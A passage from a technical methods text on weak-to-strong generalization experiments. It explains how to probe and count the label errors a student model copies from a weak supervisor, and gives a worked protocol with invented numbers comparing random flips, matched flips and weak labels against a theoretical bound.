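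These results don't show that a student could copy the errors, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the weak model's features, and the imitability check needs the student's features. The probe's input also needs to exclude the weak label. With both a review and its label as input, a probe can detect random flips just by classifying the review, since a rave marked "negative" is obviously wrong. Random flips are a useful control, because the same probe should have an AUC of about 0.5 on them.

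A high AUC doesn't prove that errors will remain after averaging. In the earlier construction with flip rates of 10% and 40%, a probe that can tell the two halves apart has an AUC of 0.70, yet most labels in each half are correct. A better measure is the share of errors that fall on examples where a well-calibrated probe estimates the chance of an error to be above one half. That share is zero in this construction. For a fixed weak model whose function the student can represent, it approaches 100% as the probe gets more data.

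### Counting the errors that a student copies

The probe shows which errors a student could copy. The experimenter finds out which of them the student actually copies by training it and measuring how often it agrees with the supervisor on wrongly labelled examples.

This measure is confounded because two models share some mistakes even if both learn only from correct labels. A commenter on LessWrong raised the same problem with Wentworth's estimate in the argument over human raters, pointing out that if the two models are about the same size, a student trained on correct labels is nearly equivalent to the weak model. In that case, almost none of their shared errors are due to copying.

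Testing whether the student copies its supervisor's errors requires the ceiling model as a baseline, as in Goel and colleagues' comparison. Copying can explain a shared error only if the ceiling model gets that example right.

One ceiling model isn't quite enough, because two training runs on the same labels give different answers. A second one, trained with a different random seed, shows how many errors to expect from retraining alone. In Khan and Misri's experiments, models trained on clean labels with different seeds disagreed on about 9.5% of test examples. A model trained with partner errors disagreed with a clean one on 13.9%, so most of that difference could have arisen without any wrong labels.

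### A worked protocol

All the numbers in this example are invented. A weak model is 75% accurate on a balanced two-choice task. The experimenter has 10,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples, all with correct labels and all new to the weak model. They make four sets of training labels:

- the weak model's own labels, rounded to hard labels
- correct labels with 25% flipped at random
- correct labels flipped at random at the weak model's error rate within each cluster of each true class ("matched flips")
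- correct labels

The clusters come from the student's pretrained features. Suppose the weak model's error rate is 15% in clusters that hold 60% of the examples, 35% in clusters that hold 32%, and 60% in clusters that hold the remaining 8%. Its overall error rate is then $9+11.2+4.8=25\%$.

The experimenter trains copies of the same student on each set, with the same settings and several random seeds. Seeds matter most with little data. Two of Khan and Misri's runs on 564 clean examples differed by 2.3 points in accuracy. The results here, averaged over seeds, are:

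| Training labels | Student's accuracy | PGR | Agreement with the weak model on its 1,000 test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 1 | 300 |
| Random flips | 88% | 0.87 | 340 |
| Matched flips | 84% | 0.60 | 480 |
| Weak model's | 80% | 0.33 | 650 |

The student trained on the weak model's labels repeats 650 of the weak model's 1,000 errors. The ceiling model makes 300 of those 1,000 errors without seeing the labels. Suppose the student repeats 280 of these 300 and 370 of the other 700. A second ceiling model gets 50 of those 700 wrong, so copying accounts for roughly 370 − 50 = 320 errors, about half of the 650.

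Matched flips separate two sources of the 8-point difference between random flips and the weak model. Four points come from error rates that vary between clusters, especially clusters where most labels are wrong. The other four come from error patterns within clusters, which matched flips remove.

Other results would have different implications for a theorem about weak-to-strong generalization:

| Random flips | Matched flips | Weak model's labels | What it would mean for a theorem |
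|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 88% | 88% | Assuming random flips does no harm for this task and student |
| 88% | 80% | 80% | The theorem has to let error rates vary with the input, but can treat errors as random within clusters |
| 88% | 88% | 80% | Varying error rates aren't enough, because the student learns a pattern within clusters |
| 77% | 77% | 77% | The student can't average out even random flips, so a guarantee for unlimited data says little here |
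| 82% | 82% | 86% | The theorem omits something that makes the weak model's errors less harmful, perhaps because the ceiling model shares them |

The experiment can show whether a proof's assumptions describe the labels, though it can't refute a correct proof. Lang and colleagues' expansion theorem is one example. For a student that treats all neighbours alike, it bounds the error by $d+\alpha(1-\tfrac32c)$, where $d$ is disagreement with the weak labels, $\alpha$ is the share of wrong labels and $c$ is expansion.

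Suppose the experimenter measures $c=0.9$ for random flips and $c=0.3$ for the weak model, in both classes. The student trained on random flips disagrees with its labels on 31% of examples, so the bound on its error is $0.31-0.0875$, or about 22%. This is below the labels' error of 25%, so the theorem guarantees a gain. The student trained on the weak model's labels disagrees with them on 12.5% of examples, so its bound is $0.125+0.1375$, or about 26%. This student's actual error is 20%, so it improved on its supervisor, but the theorem doesn't explain why. An experimenter who tested only random flips would not have found a gain that the theorem leaves unexplained.

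### Uses of simulated errors

Simulation is the right way to check a derivation, because the experimenter can make every assumption true. Li and Cai used it to check a formula that predicts how much a student's error increases when the experimenter uses a few correct labels to decide how far to trust each supervisor. In three settings, the formula gave 2.16, 4.31 and 8.63 (in scaled units), and the simulations gave 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65. A clear mismatch would have pointed to a mistake in the algebra or the code.

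Simulation also lets an experimenter vary one property at a time. For example, if the data has two equally large clusters, flipping 25% of the labels in both, 10% in one and 40% in the other, or 0% in one and 50% in the other gives the same overall accuracy, so only the concentration of errors changes. Damaging inputs gives less control. Islam and colleagues found that as damage became more severe, the error rate could keep rising while the variation between examples levelled off or fell.

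Finally, random flips are an optimistic reference point. In the invented example, this student could reach 88% from labels that are 75% accurate if the errors had no pattern. That isn't a strict upper limit, since Gu and colleagues' more realistic errors were easier to learn from than random flips on CIFAR-100, and Wen and colleagues' models did better with their own errors when a prompt held few examples. The reference point is most likely to be optimistic on two-choice tasks with plenty of labels.
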